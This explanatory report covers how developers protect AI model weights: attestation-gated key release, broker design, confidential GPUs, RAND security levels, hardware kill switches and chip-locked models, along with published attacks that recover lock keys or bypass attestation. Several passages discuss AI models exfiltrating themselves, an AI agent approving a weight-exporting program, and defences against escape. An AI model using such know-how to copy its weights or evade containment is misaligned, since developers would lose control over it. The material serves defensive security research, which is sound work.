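Suppose a developer approves a serving program whose hash begins with 7c1e. A customer's engineer adds a single line that writes the decrypted weights to a disk and then recompiles the program. The new hash begins with b940. The engineer runs the altered program on the same approved machine and asks the broker for the key:

| Check | Approved program | Altered program |
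|---|---|---|
| Is the challenge fresh? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the chip's signature valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the certificates valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the measurement on the list? | Yes (7c1e) | No (b940) |
| Does the broker release the key? | Yes | No |

The chip signs an accurate measurement of the altered program without checking whether the program is acceptable, and that measurement reveals the engineer's change.

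Siddique ran a software version of this test for the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026). The broker released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused the other because it was not on the accepted list. Siddique adds that the broker must have a way to identify the trusted manifest before any request arrives. Otherwise the engineer could write a new manifest that approves b940, sign it with different keys and submit it with the request.

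The check confirms which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. An approved version that contained a function for exporting weights would pass every check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone with a stake in the system's security to be able to read the source code. They also recommend reproducible builds, in which two parties compile the same code separately and get identical files. Without this, whoever compiles the program, or anyone who had broken into their computers, could add a hidden function, and the developer and the custodian would approve the program's hash without knowing the function was there.

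A measurement can also miss programs that operators start after a machine launches. Confidential AI, a company that sells a key-release system, describes this problem in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*. Its attestations cover only what a machine loads at launch, so two programs started later on the same machine would have the same attestation. If the broker checked nothing else, either program could collect a key meant for the other. The company had to add a separate way to identify each program. In its finished design, even an approved program gets no key if someone starts it with different settings.

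Harmless changes also lead to refusals. A security update changes the hash just as the engineer's extra line did, so the developer has to approve the new version before anyone can use it. The developer then has to remove the old version from the approved list. If the old version has a known flaw and stays approved, an attacker can run it on a genuine chip, pass every check without a stolen key or forged signature, and use the flaw to reach the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack ("enclave" is another name for a TEE).

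### Who controls the key broker

A thief who doesn't know the key can try to change the broker's rules for releasing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the system that holds the key.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the cloud company's own key service, which may already support attestation. But anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account can then find the encrypted weights in storage, make one simple change to the release policy and decrypt them. The cloud company could do the same, even though the design was partly meant to avoid having to trust it.

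The developer can instead run the broker on its own machine, possibly at a different company. This prevents the cloud company from controlling the release policy, but the developer has to build a secure key store and write software that checks attestations correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider both difficult. A mistake in the checking software could let an attacker's program pass as the approved one.

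The third option is to run the broker inside a TEE, so that the key is created there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's 2024 report as effectively requiring this for models that need the report's two highest security levels. This can be awkward because some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own. A broker inside one would have to stay on indefinitely and keep the key in its encrypted memory.

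Whatever the location, they recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the broker offline except when an approved machine needs to load the weights. That would give an intruder much less time to misuse the broker. It would suit a developer that loads a model onto a few machines and runs it there for weeks better than a large commercial service, where machines start and stop all the time.

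This part of the design is weakest against insiders. If an employee or an AI agent puts a weight-exporting program on the approved list, the chip will measure it correctly and the broker will release the key. Requiring two signatures on the manifest helps, as long as no single person or agent controls both signing keys.

### What happens when authorisation expires

A broker can refuse to release a key, but it can't take one back from a machine that already has it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation article, Weight Custody Manifest deals with this by requiring the serving program to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If the program doesn't renew in time, it must stop serving requests and wipe the key.

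The program enforces this rule on itself. The developer has some assurance that it will do so, because the broker releases the key only to a program whose measurement it recognises, and the developer can check beforehand that this program obeys the rule. A customer who removes the rule changes the measurement and loses access at the next launch. Disconnecting the machine from the network prevents renewal, so the program should then stop. The program also needs a clock that the customer cannot control, because with a false time it might keep running long after its authorisation had lapsed. Siddique therefore tells deployment teams to connect the renewal mechanism to a suitable time source.

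Suppose the program renews its permission every 12 hours and last did so at noon. If the developer withdraws permission at 1 p.m., the program can keep running until midnight. Hourly renewal would cut the longest delay from 12 hours to one, but then even a short failure of the broker could stop every customer's model.

Withdrawing or wiping the key does not erase weights that the program has already decrypted. Once the model has loaded into GPU memory, it no longer needs the key, so something else has to clear that memory. On the H100, a security processor wipes the protected region and deletes the session keys when the GPU resets. But someone or something has to trigger the reset, and the developer can't confirm remotely that it has happened. Siddique similarly notes that a change of state in the example Python program doesn't prove that a real machine has erased the key from its memory.

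Expiry therefore works well against a customer whose contract has ended and who has only the encrypted file and an approved program. Even hourly renewal would be too slow to stop someone who can copy the decrypted weights within minutes.

Renewal could at least include a new check of the machine. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the research organisation MITRE and two companies, points out that most systems check a machine once, usually when it starts, and assume that nothing changes afterwards. An intruder could take over a program after it passes this check and make it send data out.

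One proposal is to collect evidence throughout a program's life, in three layers: the hardware and firmware, the files the program started from, and its behaviour while running. A component in or next to the trusted execution environment (TEE) compares this evidence with expected values and sends out a signed verdict. If the verdict is bad, the organisation can cut off access to keys. The evidence is inspected locally partly because it may include gigabytes of memory, which is too much to send out at every check.

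Continuous checks would shorten the time a compromised machine goes unnoticed. They would be most useful against an intruder who needs hours or days to copy the weights, for instance because of a cap on outgoing data like the one in the SL5 draft.

### What protection costs in speed

Confidential computing avoids the enormous slowdown of homomorphic encryption because the chips calculate on plaintext. On an H100, even the GPU memory that holds the weights is unencrypted, so the multiplications should run at close to normal speed. The extra work comes from passing data between the CPU and the GPU, because the CPU has to encrypt the data and copy it to the staging buffer, and the GPU has to decrypt it.

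How much this matters depends on how often a model uses that connection. Suppose, for illustration, that it carries 50 gigabytes per second normally and 4 with encryption. Loading a 16-gigabyte model would take 4 seconds instead of about a third of a second, but the model is loaded only once. If the server then produces 5,000 tokens per second at 4 bytes each, it sends 20 kilobytes per second, far too little to strain the connection. However, each transfer also adds a fixed delay, so a system that makes very many small transfers could slow down noticeably.

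But if the model does not fit in GPU memory, the server has to load some of the weights from the CPU for every pass. Loading 10 gigabytes would take a protected server 2.5 seconds per pass instead of 0.2, so it could be up to 12.5 times slower. Sharing each pass among many users would spread the transfer time across them.

Researchers have treated the slowdown as a problem, and Gu and colleagues cite six papers from 2024 and 2025 on the performance of NVIDIA's system. One describes PipeLLM, which predicts what data the GPU will need and encrypts it in advance, so that the GPU spends less time waiting. For developers who keep the whole model in GPU memory, the inconvenience may matter more than the slowdown. Engineers lose the debugging tools and performance counters they normally use to find out why a model is slow, and every software update needs a new approval.

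### What the tests of Weight Custody Manifest cover

Weight Custody Manifest is still a developer preview. It consists of a specification, a Python software kit and a public set of 91 tests. The tests are divided into four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases, and cover areas including manifest signatures, key release and the handling of keys after release. The reference software passes all of them.

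The tests run without confidential hardware. Pogorelec reports that the public demonstration puts the broker and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. The test suite uses made-up root certificates instead of the chipmakers' and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. A pass shows that the software responds correctly to the evidence it receives, for example by refusing a measurement that isn't on the list. It doesn't show whether a real GPU's evidence would be trustworthy. Siddique calls the run a self-test rather than an independent certification.

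OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The hardware runs are better evidence than the demonstration because they suggest that the protocol works with genuine chips. But a successful run shows only that an approved machine can get the key. Containment depends on whether an unapproved machine posing as an approved one would be refused, and testing that requires people to try to break the system with the time and access a real attacker would have.

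A broker can verify that a signature came from a particular attestation key, but it cannot detect whether an attacker has extracted that key from the chip. No specification of this kind can fix this weakness. OPAQUE acknowledges it and refers readers to published research on physical attacks.

Written specifications help auditors catch mistakes in design and configuration. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many that could make a system insecure even if its components are sound, such as releasing keys to a program in debugging mode or letting too many people edit the broker's policy. Flaws in the chips are harder to find this way. NVIDIA's overview of its confidential mode omitted the fact that parts of the command traffic were unencrypted, which Gu and colleagues discovered only by examining a working machine.

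## What developers have deployed and what security frameworks ask for

Several companies already run AI services inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Most do so to hide customers' data from whoever operates the machines, and such a service may do nothing to stop a copied model from running. Products that protect the model weights also exist, but the largest developers have so far described only plans and work in progress.

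### Services that hide users' data

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp are often called private AI clouds. A phone or app sends a request to a data centre, which processes it in a protected environment where the company's own staff are not supposed to be able to read it. Outsiders can check this only in part. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open system of the same kind, criticises Google's version for being closed source and having no released program file for others to inspect.

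Cohere, a Canadian developer, added similar protection to its Model Vault service on September 16, 2026. Model Vault gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the service pairs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud company can read the customer's data, and that every response comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether the system runs a new check for each request or only when the machine starts.

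OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across a customer's related requests without showing the content to staff. In one version, the customer holds the encryption key, but that key protects the customer's text, not the model.

A private AI cloud can hide users' prompts from its operator without hiding the model's weights. The operator often owns the model and may keep unencrypted copies elsewhere, which would run on any suitable machine. The hardware that protects prompts could also protect the weights if the operator stored them only in encrypted form and released the key only to attested machines, but an operator can promise to protect users' data without doing this.

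### Products that hide weights from the machine's owner

A developer that lends its model to a customer has to protect the model on a machine the customer controls. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration, built with the startup Mithril Security, in which a "custodian" leased a model to a "borrower". The borrower ran the model on its own machine but could not read the weights. The custodian got a trustworthy count of how much the borrower used the model, and an off-switch that the borrower could not remove. The demonstration ran on Intel processors rather than GPUs, and its makers said it was not necessarily deployable as it stood, because of its performance and because some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures.

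Commercial versions now use GPUs. According to BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds*, Corvex released a product in March 2026 that checks a machine by remote attestation before decrypting the weights. BriefGlance's summary also says the weights stay encrypted within GPU memory, which would be wrong for an H100, whose GPU memory is unencrypted. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (Lahiri, 2026) similarly argues that organisations need ways to verify customer-owned machines before releasing models to them.

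| System | What it hides, and from whom | Would a copy of the stored weights run elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI clouds (Apple, Google, Meta) | Users' requests, from the operator | Depends on how the company stores them |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Prompts and answers, from Cohere and the cloud company | Depends on how Cohere stores them |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Customers' content, from OpenAI's staff | It has no effect on this |
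| Future of Life Institute demonstration | Weights, from the borrower | Not without the key |
| Corvex's product | Weights, from the cloud company | Not without the key |

### OpenAI's 2024 proposal and what came after

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) proposed six security measures, mainly to prevent theft. The first would give every GPU its own cryptographic identity. A developer could then encrypt weights for one GPU or a group of them, and the weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded on the chip. If this were fully realised, only GPUs belonging to authorised parties could decrypt the model. Someone who broke into the storage system or the host computer would get an unreadable file.

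OpenAI called success "far from given". It said confidential computing for GPUs had only just reached the market and needed investment before it could serve many large models. Earlier versions for CPUs had had vulnerabilities, and OpenAI expected the GPU versions to have some too.

OpenAI's later statements don't say whether it built this. In a document on its partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI lists "hardware-backed security" among its protections, without explaining which hardware or what it protects. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, says the company encrypts unreleased weights when they are stored and when they are sent over networks. It does not mention encryption while the model is running, although OpenAI says its list of protections is not exhaustive.

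OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is about a different danger, the behaviour of the company's own models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes (sealed-off environments) for code that its models write. It also redesigned its network controls so that one compromised program could not by itself open a route to the internet, and expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. These measures make it harder for a model to get out, but none of them would disable a copy that had already left.

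Anthropic's main public contribution is the design paper it wrote with Pattern Labs, which *OpenPcc* notes came without a deployable implementation. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues described collaborations between Microsoft and OpenAI, and between Amazon and Anthropic, to bring confidential inference into production. They called these efforts "underway" but said the gap between demonstrations and production systems was substantial, and they named managing keys at scale as one obstacle.

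elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" at its highest security level. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs, Google's own AI chips, did not yet have this feature and said that more demand might put it on the roadmap.

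None of this shows how well any company protects its weights today. A well-defended developer might say very little, because RAND advises companies facing state attackers to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive, while a poorly defended one could use a phrase like "hardware-backed security" to describe a single component. Audits help, and OpenAI says it commissions several kinds, but outsiders can't learn where the weights exist in plaintext from a certificate for a whole security programme. Someone independent would have to trace every copy of a model and check which machines can decrypt it.

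### Which chips support it

In early 2026, elsiejang1 concluded from public documentation that, among the accelerators American frontier developers used, only NVIDIA's GPUs had confidential computing on the chip itself. Other chipmakers may have added it since.

| Accelerator | Confidential computing |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Yes, the first GPU to have it (shipped in July 2023) |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Yes, and it also encrypts traffic between GPUs |
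| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes, across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them |
| AMD Instinct | Only through a TEE on the CPU |
| Google TPU v7 | Not on the chip, though it has secure boot and a built-in root of trust |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Not on the chip, though Amazon's platform can attest the software before decrypting weights |

The entry for Vera Rubin comes from VentureBeat, which reported NVIDIA's announcement of the system in January 2026. Encrypted links matter for frontier models, which run across many GPUs.

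A stolen file might fail to run even where the table has a "no". Amazon's attestation, for example, could keep the key from an unapproved machine. But once the weights are decrypted, someone who controls the host computer may be able to read them from an accelerator that has no protection of its own. Google runs its private AI cloud on TPUs, and because the system is closed, outsiders can't easily tell what protects the data there.

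This matters because developers use several kinds of chip. Anthropic uses NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's chips, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom to add to its NVIDIA fleet. According to elsiejang1, weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. A thief who can choose a target will go for unprotected machines, and needs only one plaintext copy. Protection still helps against a thief who can reach only the protected machines. A developer could keep its most sensitive models off the less secure chips, but elsiejang1 expects this to get harder as fleets become more varied.

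### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report is the usual reference for how well a developer should protect its weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a system should be able to withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted in storage |
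| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Few central copies, which staff can use only in ways that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or weights stored only inside a special device |

RAND first asks for confidential computing at SL4, "when available" and on three conditions. The TEE must withstand physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be created inside the TEE and stored nowhere else. And the TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's responses. RAND noted that GPUs did not meet the first condition in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that commercial chipmakers still left physical attacks out of their threat models. Switching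 on confidential mode would therefore not be enough to satisfy SL4 as RAND wrote it.

At SL5, RAND's special device would hold the weights as well as the key, and would allow inference and limited retraining without ever outputting the weights. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed purpose-built SL5 facilities that developers could build with existing technology. They would rely on strict partitions and on data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Because their software would be fixed and their connections limited, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Partitions and diodes prevent exfiltration, but making a stolen copy useless would still require encrypting the weights.

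The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets stricter requirements for chips. An accelerator would have to keep the host computer out of its memory without relying on any software on that host. According to the draft, this isolation still depends on a TEE in the CPU on NVIDIA's Blackwell. The accelerator would also have to resist tampering wherever it holds plaintext, possibly by erasing the data. Another gap is defense against composition attacks, in which someone combines individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks weights. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and warn that developers must approach chipmakers early because new hardware features take years.

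### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the code calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity" to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. A developer could meet this aim in several ways. The introduction to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* says that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, so expectations could rise as confidential computing matures. It also allows alternatives that a developer can show to be equally secure.

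The code asks each developer for a framework with a "high-level description" of the measures it has taken or plans to take. OpenAI's governance framework is one example. Even if a developer complied fully, the public would get only a summary, which may not separate what the company has built from what it plans to build.

Official technical guidance lags behind the hardware. According to elsiejang1, the US standards institute NIST last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, five months before the first GPU with the feature shipped, and the update covered only ordinary processors. The British government was still collecting views on secure AI infrastructure in February 2026, when the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group, responded.

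### Off-switches in the hardware

OpenAI's 2024 proposal also mentioned research into remote "kill switches" that would cut off a data centre or wipe its data if someone broke in. The company's head of hardware, Richard Ho, later asked for something similar to guard against the models themselves. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Ho says that software safety work assumes that the hardware will work as intended and that people can always shut it off, and that as a hardware engineer he wants to make sure this is true. His ideas include real-time kill switches in AI clusters and sensors for abnormal behaviour.

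Like any shutdown switch, this would not stop a model that had moved to other machines, unless the weights could run only on chips with the switch. The Future of Life Institute's demonstration combined a shutdown switch with such a restriction. The custodian could shut down a model on the borrower's own machine because the borrower had no readable copy to run elsewhere.

### A needed layer, or misplaced trust?

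Many security specialists regard hardware encryption as essential. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report and found overwhelming agreement on only two points, one being that confidential computing is the strategic next step for protecting weights. The experts disagreed about much else at the higher security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In the study by Gekker and colleagues, leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities, and a tamper-resistant module for weights eighth. The argument for both is that only hardware can protect the weights once they are decrypted. Several of the study's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers, though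 RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

The opposing worry is that the label will lead people to trust the hardware too much. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short guide, repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". RAND's own 2024 report contradicts this for GPUs, and researchers have since broken several enclaves in the laboratory. Marketing can also mislead without being false. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* promises that even administrators with full system privileges cannot reach a model inside the enclave, but a hurried reader might not notice that this promise doesn't cover an administrator who opens the machine.

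Both sides can accept that the encryption is useful but imperfect. OpenAI said as much in 2024, and RAND calls for four independent layers of security at SL4. How developers behave once they have the encryption matters more. Gekker and colleagues see an advantage in companies being able to run closed models on customers' own servers, and the Future of Life Institute imagined the United States leasing models to allied countries. Each new location adds hosts, some owned by people with a motive to attack, and this could cancel out the safety that encryption adds to each host. The encryption is a clear gain for a developer that would have used those data centres anyway.

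The debate is mostly about theft. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and the European requirement covers unauthorised release, access and theft. Thiergart and colleagues also consider models that try to exfiltrate themselves, and expect defences against states to cover much of that risk. Gekker and colleagues list AI attacks on the system's own infrastructure as a separate priority. OpenAI's 2026 measures and Ho's kill switches target misbehaving models, but they rely on isolation, monitoring and shutdown rather than on making a copy useless. This is a little surprising, since physical attacks are less of a worry when an AI acts alone.

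One measure in RAND's SL4 comes close to a test of escape. Inside the protected system, developers would place software that constantly tries to copy itself and contact a server on the internet, to see whether anything can get out. To test host dependency too, they would have to copy the AI system to an unapproved machine and try to start it.

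## Experiments with models locked to a chip or split in two

Some researchers have altered the model itself so that it gives poor answers on the wrong hardware, even when the weights are decrypted. If this worked well, it would still help in case (b), after a thief has copied plaintext weights. The evidence comes from controlled experiments that measure how well a locked model performs without the right chip. Several teams also attacked their own locks, and other researchers have since broken some of those locks.

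### Secrets from manufacturing variation

A lock of this kind needs a secret that only the right machine has. A physical unclonable function (PUF) can derive one from tiny manufacturing flaws in a chip. For example, when the power comes on, each cell of a chip's fast memory settles at 0 or 1 depending on small differences between its transistors, so the start-up pattern of many cells can identify the chip. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found such patterns in NVIDIA's GPUs, although the company doesn't advertise them. The paper estimates an error rate of about 5% in reading the pattern, so the chip needs an error-correcting method, called a fuzzy extractor, to produce the same key every time.

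Software can then use the fingerprint to scramble the stored weights. Suppose a model has the weights 0.2, −0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, and the chip's fingerprint is the bits 10. The 1 means "swap the first pair" and the 0 means "leave the second pair", so the file contains −0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1. The right chip regenerates 10 and undoes the swap. A chip whose fingerprint is 01 leaves the first pair swapped and also swaps the second, so every weight ends up in the wrong place.

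Swapping weights takes little computation, but it hides much less than a real cipher does. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (Basak, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested a published scheme that swaps columns of weights in a small network for reading handwritten digits. The scheme's designers reported that accuracy fell from 96% to 53% without the key, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. They estimated that a thief would face 2^768 possible keys.

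The attack needed the scrambled weights, the network's design and 5,000 labelled images, but no access to the PUF. In about seven minutes on an ordinary server, it recovered 85% of the key and brought accuracy back to 93%. A new network trained on the same images reached only 59%, so the scrambled file was still very useful to a thief. Basak and colleagues made the task somewhat easier by using one 256-bit key for all three layers, whereas the designers had assumed three separate keys in their estimate. Even so, the number of possible keys is clearly a poor guide to a lock's strength if the scrambling is weak.

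### Soft locks

Clifford and colleagues divide their locks into soft and hard. A soft-locked model still runs on unauthorised hardware, but much less accurately or more slowly. A hard-locked model does no better there than random guessing. In both cases, they assume the thief has the locked weights and knows the model's design, but lacks the authorised hardware.

Soft locks exploit differences in what chips can do efficiently. Some chips have circuits that save time by skipping weights equal to zero. Developers take advantage of this by pruning a model, which means setting some of its weights to zero. Chips also support different number formats, and developers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to a shorter format. A soft lock makes the model accurate in one such form and inaccurate in another. For pruning, Clifford and colleagues retrain the model to minimise this quantity:

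L(f(x, p₁), y) + λ (ε − L(f(x, p₂), y))²

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, and f(x, p) is the model's answer when a share p of its weights has been pruned. This share is p₁ in the authorised form of the model and p₂ in the unauthorised form. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is. The first term is smaller when the authorised form gives better answers. The second is smallest when the unauthorised form's loss equals a chosen bad value, ε, and λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

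In the image experiments, λ was 1 and ε was 5. With the most common type of loss, a model that guesses evenly among ten categories has a loss of about 2.3. A loss of 5 means the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7%. Suppose the loss starts at 0.2 in the authorised form and 0.3 in the unauthorised form. The total is 0.2 + 4.7², or about 22.3. If retraining raises the unauthorised loss to 4.8 and leaves the authorised loss unchanged, the total falls to 0.24.

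The results below are for ResNet-18 and ViT-B, which classify images, and BERT, an older language model used here to judge whether a film review is positive. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 categories.

| Model and task | Unauthorised form | Accuracy in authorised form | Accuracy in unauthorised form |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 25% of weights pruned | 93% | 10% |
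| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 25% of weights pruned | 93% | 1% |
| BERT, film reviews | 25% of weights pruned | 93% | 50% |
| ResNet-18, 32-bit numbers | 8-bit floating-point numbers | 90% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integers | 8-bit floating-point numbers | 47% | 41% |

The pruning locks reduced all three models to guessing for unauthorised users, with almost no loss of performance for authorised users. In the last row, where the two formats were equally precise, the lock failed. It ruined the model for authorised users, whose results barely differed from everyone else's.

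A thief with suitable data can try to retrain the model. When Clifford and colleagues did this with image models locked at 50% pruning, most of the accuracy returned after about five passes through the data. Models locked at 5% or 25% never fully recovered. Another attack, which needed no retraining, restored much of the performance in some set-ups and hardly any in others.

The thief can also leave the lock in place and imitate the authorised form in software, which preserves the model's accuracy but slows it down. Clifford and colleagues measured the slowdown on OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights. Imitating a heavily pruned form cut its speed at reading prompts from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second, and imitating 8-bit integers cut it from 3,505 to 1,865. A thief would need about twice as many chips to make up the lost speed, which might make a commercial service unviable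 but would be a minor obstacle for a state.

### Hard locks and the 20-bit ceiling

A hard lock turns a fingerprint into a key and uses it to scramble the weights. In tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.4% with the right fingerprint and 10% with any other. Clifford and colleagues tried three sources for the fingerprint, and they summarise all their methods as follows:

| Lock | Method | Effect on the wrong hardware | Cost of breaking the lock | Cost to authorised users |
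|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Pruning | Slower or less accurate | Moderate, similar to fine-tuning | Small |
| Soft | Number format | Slower or less accurate | Moderate, similar to fine-tuning | Small |
| Hard | Clock fingerprint | No useful accuracy | High | Moderate |
| Hard | Rounding-error fingerprint | No useful accuracy | High | Moderate |
| Hard | PUF based on start-up memory | No useful accuracy | Infeasible | Small |

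The clock fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do a fixed series of additions. It has five hexadecimal digits, or 20 bits, so there are at most 1,048,576 possible fingerprints. For the small test model, trying one took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time, depending on how the lock scrambled the weights. Trying them all would take 4 to 33 days on one processor core, or less than an hour on a thousand. Clifford and colleagues expect guessing to take more computation with larger models, because in their stronger designs a thief has to run the model to check each guess. A PUF can provide a 256-bit key, which is too long to guess for a model of any size.

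The clock fingerprint also identifies a type of chip rather than an individual one. The RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 8000, which share a chip design, gave the same value. Such a fingerprint might be enough to keep a model off phones and older computers, but it would do little to contain a model locked to a type of GPU that cloud companies rent out, since a thief could rent one too. Fingerprints based on rounding errors are also the same for all GPUs of one model. They change with the version of the AI software, so a routine update could lock out legitimate users.

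A PUF can tie the weights to one chip, but then each chip needs its own locked file. If a chip fails, its file becomes useless, so the developer has to keep a master copy elsewhere and protect it another way. A hard lock also restores the true weights in memory when the model loads, so it works much like ordinary encryption with an unusual key and gives no protection in case (b).

Clifford and colleagues acknowledge these limits, writing that "none of the mechanisms described in this paper on their own provide security" and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and the right access could get around them. They intend the locks to complement encryption and trusted execution environments (TEEs), and their threat model excludes anyone with physical access to the authorised hardware.

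### Training the key into the network

Other designs make the key part of the calculation, so someone who can read the weights still can't run the model properly without it. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposed the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), in which some of the network's units are each assigned a secret bit stored in the chip. If the bit is 1, the hardware flips the sign of the number entering that unit's final step, turning 0.8 into −0.8, for example. The developer trains the model with these flips in place, so the weights suit that key. The developer can even publish the weights. Without the key, accuracy fell by 73 to 80 percentage points.

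Chakraborty and colleagues reported that HPNN was robust to fine-tuning, in which a thief retrains the stolen model on a limited amount of data. But *Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) points out that in the HPNN team's own tests, a thief with 10% of the training data got back to 82% accuracy on pictures of clothing and 79% on CIFAR-10. The HPNN team argued that fine-tuning from a wrong key took more computing than training a new model. That gives someone who could train the model anyway no economic reason to steal it, but it offers little protection if the aim is to keep a dangerous model from working.

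Deep-Lock encrypts every weight separately with keys derived from one master key. It requires the key for every query, which is meant to keep an unlocked model from ever sitting in memory. Ordinary software often checks a licence once and then leaves the unlocked program in memory. In the same fine-tuning test, with 10% of the training data, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. This suggests that the encrypted weights gave the thief no advantage, though a thief with that much data could still discard them and train a new model. The delay from decrypting the weights for every query was small for the two smaller networks and more noticeable for the largest, which had only 1.25 million weights.

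*Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) later tested HPNN against a stronger attacker, who had the published weights and could also query a working, authorised device, as any customer could. The attack required no training data or physical access to the key, and it recovered every bit of the key in every trial. For the longest key tested, 196 bits, the attack took 21 minutes and about 123,000 queries on ResNet-18, and just under two hours and 96,000 queries on a vision transformer, using a single workstation.

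In the same tests, the larger models worked almost as well with a wrong key as with the right one. With random wrong 196-bit keys, ResNet-18 scored 94.9%, against 95.2% with the right key, and the vision transformer scored 98.0%, against 98.9%. A wrong 128-bit key had been enough to make a small digit-reading network far less accurate. Flipping a few signs probably matters less in a network with many more units, so a larger model would need a much longer key. Li and colleagues concluded that HPNN and all the variants they could foresee were insecure. They suggested building keys into the arithmetic circuits of AI chips instead, but left this for future research.

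### Locks that look for a secret pattern

*Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) locks a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Attackers normally use backdoors against AI systems. Here the trigger is a three-by-three-pixel pattern in the image, and the hidden behaviour is giving correct answers. The team trains the model on images that have the pattern and correct labels, and on images that have no pattern and random wrong labels. The authorised device is supposed to generate the pattern from its hardware fingerprint and add it to every image.

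The protected ResNet-18 scored 94.13% on CIFAR-10 with the trigger and 6.02% without it. An unprotected model scored 94.23%, so authorised users lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The score without the trigger is below the 10% expected from guessing because the model was trained to give wrong answers when the trigger is missing.

The team tested removal in three ways. Fine-tuning with 100 ordinary images changed the unauthorised accuracy by less than half a percentage point. This was a mild test, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and the Deep-Lock test gave the attacker a tenth of the training data. Two standard tools for finding backdoors restored accuracy to at most 37%. An attacker who knew that the model had such a lock restored ResNet-18 to over 90%. The team's own tests therefore broke the lock that produced the figures of 94.13% and 6.02%.

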